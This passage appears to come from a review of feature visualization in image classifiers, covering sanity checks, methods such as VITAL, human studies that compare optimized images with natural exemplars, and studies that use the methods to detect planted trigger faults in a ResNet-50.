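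Here v is the correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, d is the correlation between photographs of different classes, and s is the correlation between photographs of the same class. If d were 0.3, s were 0.5 and v were 0.32, the score would be 0.1.

Through the first two thirds of the layers, the score stayed close to 0, meaning that a visualization of a cat had about as much in common with a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza did. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Ordinary unfamiliarity does not seem to explain the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the network processed photographs of the same class in those datasets much more similarly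 than it processed visualizations and ImageNet photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is broader than their test, which covers only the output units of one network. A score of 1 is also a questionable target. Photographs of airplanes share blue skies as well as wings, and a good visualization should leave out the sky if the unit does not need it, so even a perfect one might score below 1. But this can hardly explain scores near 0 in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects and so should detect a wing in a visualization.

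Robust networks may narrow the gap. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations and photographs activated units over more similar ranges in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one, and some units in the robust network responded slightly more to a photograph than to their own visualization. But that network's accuracy on ImageNet was only 63.9%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

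### Borrowing from real images

Another response is to look for images that produce natural activations throughout the network. Tagade and Rumbelow tried this in *Prototype Generation* (2023), and *VITAL* does it by copying statistics from real images. For a class, these statistics come from random photographs of that class, and for a hidden unit, from the image patches that activate it most. In a few chosen layers, the method sorts each channel's activations for the generated image and for the real images, then changes the generated image to reduce the squared differences between the sorted values. For example, if a channel has the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 at four positions in the generated image, and 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 in the real images, the method pairs them by rank, and every generated value should fall by 0.1. The method ignores where the values occur, but matching how many are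 high discourages the repeated motifs that often fill optimized images.

A ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.9% of the class images from *VITAL*, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier method of 2017. *VITAL* matches the whole distribution of each channel in the network's last block, including the average, and a ResNet-50 computes its class scores from those averages. A well-matched image should therefore get the right label almost automatically, which makes the 99.9% less impressive than it looks. The figure for MACO is also surprisingly low, since other classifiers recognized most of the images that Fel and colleagues made with it from a ResNetV2. The comparison may depend heavily on the network and the settings.

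A more independent test used CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. CLIP recognized the intended class in 66.6% of the images from *VITAL*, 12.9% of those from MACO, and 69.1% of real photographs. The *VITAL* images are much better pictures of the class than MACO's, but the test does not show whether they are also better pictures of what the unit detects.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give up the search for a best image altogether. They criticize activation maximization, in which they include *VITAL*, for drifting away from natural images, and collections of top photographs for depending on an arbitrary cutoff. Instead, they sample from natural images after reweighting them by activation:

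q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(β s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is its activation, and β sets the strength of the reweighting. Suppose 1% of images have an activation of 5 and the rest have 0. With β = 1, each image in the 1% counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as before, so these images make up 60% of the samples. The reweighted distribution is the closest to natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of all distributions with the same average activation. Zhou and colleagues draw the samples by steering a diffusion model, a type of image generator, towards images that activate a chosen feature of the vision model DINOv3.

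Relying on real images brings back the correlations that optimization was supposed to remove. Suppose a unit responds only to snouts, and 90% of natural images with a snout also contain grass. The factor e^(βs) in the formula is the same with or without the grass, so 90% of the sampled snouts will come with grass too, and a viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to the grass. The sanity check would not catch this problem. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects only grass, in a network trained on photographs where all the cows stand on grass. A visualization with realistic cows on grass would pass the check.

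*VITAL* offers a partial remedy, mainly for hidden units. It multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the target unit's response. If a unit detects beaks, the grass behind the bird should count for little. The remedy depends on accurate estimates, which come from another interpretability method with its own errors.

### Checking against other evidence

A more reliable way to tell whether a unit responds to the snout or the grass is to vary one and keep the other fixed. Olah's group tested curve units this way, using artificial curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that the units' response tolerated a wide range of radii and barely depended on colour, brightness or texture. They also classified photographs from the dataset to check that the units had no other important function. Weak responses came from things that resemble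 curves, such as edges and angles. The follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), found that hand-built curve neurons responded similarly to the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of units that respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, relied more on visualizations. Its authors optimized a diverse set of images for each unit, saw the same contrast in all of them, and were reasonably confident that they would have seen any sensitivity to other patterns. The theorem is a reason for caution, because images optimized to excite a unit strongly cannot rule out a moderate response to something else.

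Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploration but not for confirmation, and always in combination with other methods, such as dataset examples. Cammarata and colleagues had already worked in much this way when they studied curve detectors. Curves are an easy case, however, because anyone can draw one with a chosen radius and angle. It is much harder to make a set of pictures of an animal in which only the snout changes.

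## What people can predict from the images

Researchers can rarely check a unit as thoroughly as they checked the curve detectors, but they can run a simpler test on any unit. If a feature visualization shows what a unit responds to, seeing it should help people predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Several groups have run this test, usually with natural exemplars for comparison.

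### The two-choice task

The task that later studies adapted comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). In each trial, a participant sees two photographs in the middle of a screen and has to pick the one that activates a particular unit very strongly. The other activates it very weakly, and guessing would be right half the time. In the standard version, nine reference images on one side of the screen strongly activate the unit, and nine on the other side activate it as little as possible. If the strong references are full of fur and only one of the two photographs shows a furry animal, that photograph is the obvious choice. The participant answers, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer.

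The reference images were either natural exemplars or optimized images made with the 2017 recipe and its diversity term. The network was Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), which suits the recipe well. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images, 92% with natural exemplars, and close to chance with no reference images. They were also more confident with natural exemplars than with optimized images, and about 3.7 seconds faster. The optimized images therefore helped, but less than the natural exemplars, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline.

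The gap looks larger after correcting for lucky guesses. If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. On this simple model, a person who scores 82% knows the answer in 64% of trials, and one who scores 92% knows it in 84%.

In a second experiment, 23 people tested on a different set of units were right 72% of the time with optimized images and 91% of the time with natural exemplars. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, the scores fell to 65% and 73%. Papers often show one optimized image per unit, so 65% may be closer to their readers' accuracy. Under the same model of guessing, 65% accuracy means that people knew the answer in only 30% of trials.

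Borowski and colleagues found that scores were only slightly higher for units hand-picked as easy to interpret than for random units, and the difference was not significant. This gives little support to critics' suspicion that published examples of feature visualization were unusually clear.

The result also held in a larger sample. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison online with 260 crowdworkers, who scored 84% with natural exemplars and 65% with optimized images.

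The task arguably favours natural exemplars, because participants choose between photographs and the exemplars are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the main purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images, which is a fair answer if the goal is prediction. But a participant can match a photograph of a dog to nine other photographs of dogs without knowing which part of the images the unit detects, so the task barely tests the supposed causal advantage of optimized images.

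### Covering part of a photograph

The main experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2021 tests that advantage more directly. The participant sees a photograph that strongly activates the unit, along with two copies of it, each with a square patch of uniform colour over a different part. One patch is placed where it reduces the activation most, and the other where it reduces it least. The participant has to say which copy activates the unit more strongly. Since both copies come from the same photograph, matching by overall resemblance helps little.

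Someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict what happens when that cause is removed. For example, people who see an optimized image full of eyes should predict that covering a dog's eyes changes the response more than covering its muzzle. If optimization isolates causes, people should make these predictions better with optimized images than with natural exemplars, even though they do worse with optimized images on the two-choice task.

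The study involved 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of five conditions. People were right 60% of the time without reference images, 67% with optimized images (the abstract gives 68%), and 66% to 67% with the three alternatives. The alternatives were natural exemplars, a mixture of five natural and four optimized images, and natural exemplars blurred everywhere except in the region that mattered most to the unit. Every kind of reference was significantly better than none, but no kind was significantly better than another.

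Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so carelessness does not seem to explain the participants' low scores. Much of the participants' performance required no knowledge of the unit, since they would have scored 63% by always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer part of the picture, such as blue sky.

This is good evidence against a large causal advantage for optimized images, at least on this network, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the test was coarse. Each patch was 90 pixels wide on a 224-by-224 picture and covered about 16% of it, so a patch over a dog's eyes would often hide much of its face as well. In some trials the two copies also produced fairly similar activations, and people tended to do worse on those. People did no better with natural exemplars than with optimized images, although they had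 in the two-choice task.

Later methods may do better. Fel and colleagues gave a similar task to 174 people, using the output units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. MACO's images helped people significantly more than images made with the 2017 method, which were not significantly better than no images. Making the less important areas transparent had no significant effect. The experiment did not include natural exemplars, so it does not show whether MACO's images help as much as natural exemplars do. *VITAL* also compared visualization methods by asking people to predict the effects of covering parts of an image.

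### More networks and less extreme photographs

Most of this evidence came from one old network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-choice task on 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, and 76,000 passed their quality checks. They made optimized images for only seven of the networks, because they found no method they trusted for the two vision transformers. For all seven, people did better with natural exemplars than with optimized images.

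The standard settings for optimized images may suit GoogLeNet but fail on other networks, so the researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit. They kept as much diversity as they could while making sure that the images activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. People still predicted less well from the optimized images than from the photographs, even though the photographs activated the units no more strongly.

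One of the seven networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Engstrom and colleagues had obtained recognizable patterns from this kind of network without regularization. People did significantly better with its optimized images than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50 or any other network except GoogLeNet. So the images from robust networks seem to be more informative as well as more pleasant to look at. Natural exemplars still helped far more, even for this network, which suggests that fragile features only partly explain why optimized images are less helpful.

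People did much worse on a harder version of the task. In the experiments so far, the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. For two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained to match pictures with text, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the strongest photographs with ones at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than 99% of photographs do. They made the weak photographs correspondingly less extreme. Scores with optimized images fell almost to chance. Scores with natural exemplars also dropped sharply, and they kept falling as the photographs became less extreme.

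This is roughly the problem that the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues warns of, but here it appeared in ordinary units. The milder photographs may have activated the units for different reasons than the extreme ones did. The researchers checked a sample of units and found that the distribution of activations had a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at the top. That makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely, though one hump can still contain several kinds of stimulus. In all these trials the reference images still came from the extremes, so the experiment does not show how well people would do with examples from the whole range of activations.

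### Answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. A participant can sometimes get the right answer by working out what the unit does not respond to. If the weakly activating references and one of the two photographs all show corn, the other photograph is probably correct, whatever the unit detects.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000, and left the weakly activating ones in place. The new references carried little or no information about what the unit detects, so people who relied on understanding the unit should have scored about 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). Both scores were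 significantly above chance, and the shortcut helped more with the ResNet-50.

That matters for comparisons between networks. The 2023 study had given the ResNet-50 a score of 83% and the transformer 80%, which made the ResNet-50 look easier to interpret. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order:

- ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23 points
- ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points (27 in the paper, perhaps because it used unrounded scores)

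However, the reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. The ResNet-50 had a higher baseline and so less room to improve. As a share of the available room, its gain is 23/40, or 57.5%, and the transformer's is 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, which is practically a tie. It is safer to conclude that the original scores do not show which network is easier to interpret.

Colin and colleagues did not retest optimized images against natural exemplars, so their experiment does not overturn that comparison. It does raise the possibility that elimination is easier with natural references, since a weakly activating photograph may look more like other weakly activating photographs than like an optimized image. This could explain some of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it, because participants in the 2020 study also did better with natural exemplars when they saw only strongly activating references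 and had no weakly activating ones to use for elimination.

Their replacement for the two-choice task removes the wrong option. People first see a MACO image of a feature, nine natural exemplars, and heatmaps that mark where the feature is active in each exemplar. They then either click where they expect the feature to appear in a new photograph or describe it in their own words. On a scale where 50 represents chance, the typical score for clicking was between 71 and 86 for the six vision transformers. People can evidently learn a good deal from this combination, but because everyone saw all three aids together, the scores can't be used to tell how much the MACO image contributed, if anything.

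### Planted triggers

In all of these experiments, participants answered questions about ordinary photographs, which gives natural exemplars an advantage. But natural exemplars cannot reveal a response to something missing from the dataset. Optimization can search beyond the dataset, so it should be most useful for finding such responses.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind with a known right answer. They planted 12 hidden faults in a ResNet-50, each with a trigger that tends to make the network choose a particular wrong class. A fork in the picture, for example, could lead it to answer "cicada". The triggers were four small pasted images (such as a smiley face), four changes to the style of the whole picture, and four everyday objects. The researchers then used nine methods to synthesize images or patches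 that would push the network towards each wrong class, and asked 1,000 people to pick out the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's results, and another 100 saw the results of all nine. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Images optimized with the 2017 Fourier parameterization were among the least useful and showed no convincing sign of success. One of the best methods on average also maximized the output unit of the wrong class, but differed mainly in its parameterization, which uses a small neural network to draw the picture. The choice of parameterization can therefore determine whether a viewer finds the fault. Visualizing hidden units closely linked to the wrong class helped less than visualizing the class itself. People did not score above 50% with any single method.

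These results led to a public contest, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. A team led by Jieun Yun beat the previous record of 49% with patches from a specially trained image generator. Contestants could also try to identify four secret triggers themselves. Two of the five entries found all four, although one of those produced lists of words instead of images. Both successful entries compared the faulty network with a normal one, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar network may not have.

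Tagade and Rumbelow's entry was the closest to ordinary feature visualization. They optimized pixels directly with only light regularization and identified three of the four secret triggers. They also noticed that maximizing a class score tends to fill the image with the normal features of the class, which can hide a subtler trigger. An image for "cicada" may show mostly insects, even if a fork would also activate the unit. They changed the objective to reduce this effect but did not eliminate it.

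Across the two studies, several methods helped people find the pasted images and the everyday objects, but the changes of style remained hard to find. Even the successes probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, and that real faults may be much harder to find. Choosing from eight options is also easier than real debugging, where there is no list containing the answer.
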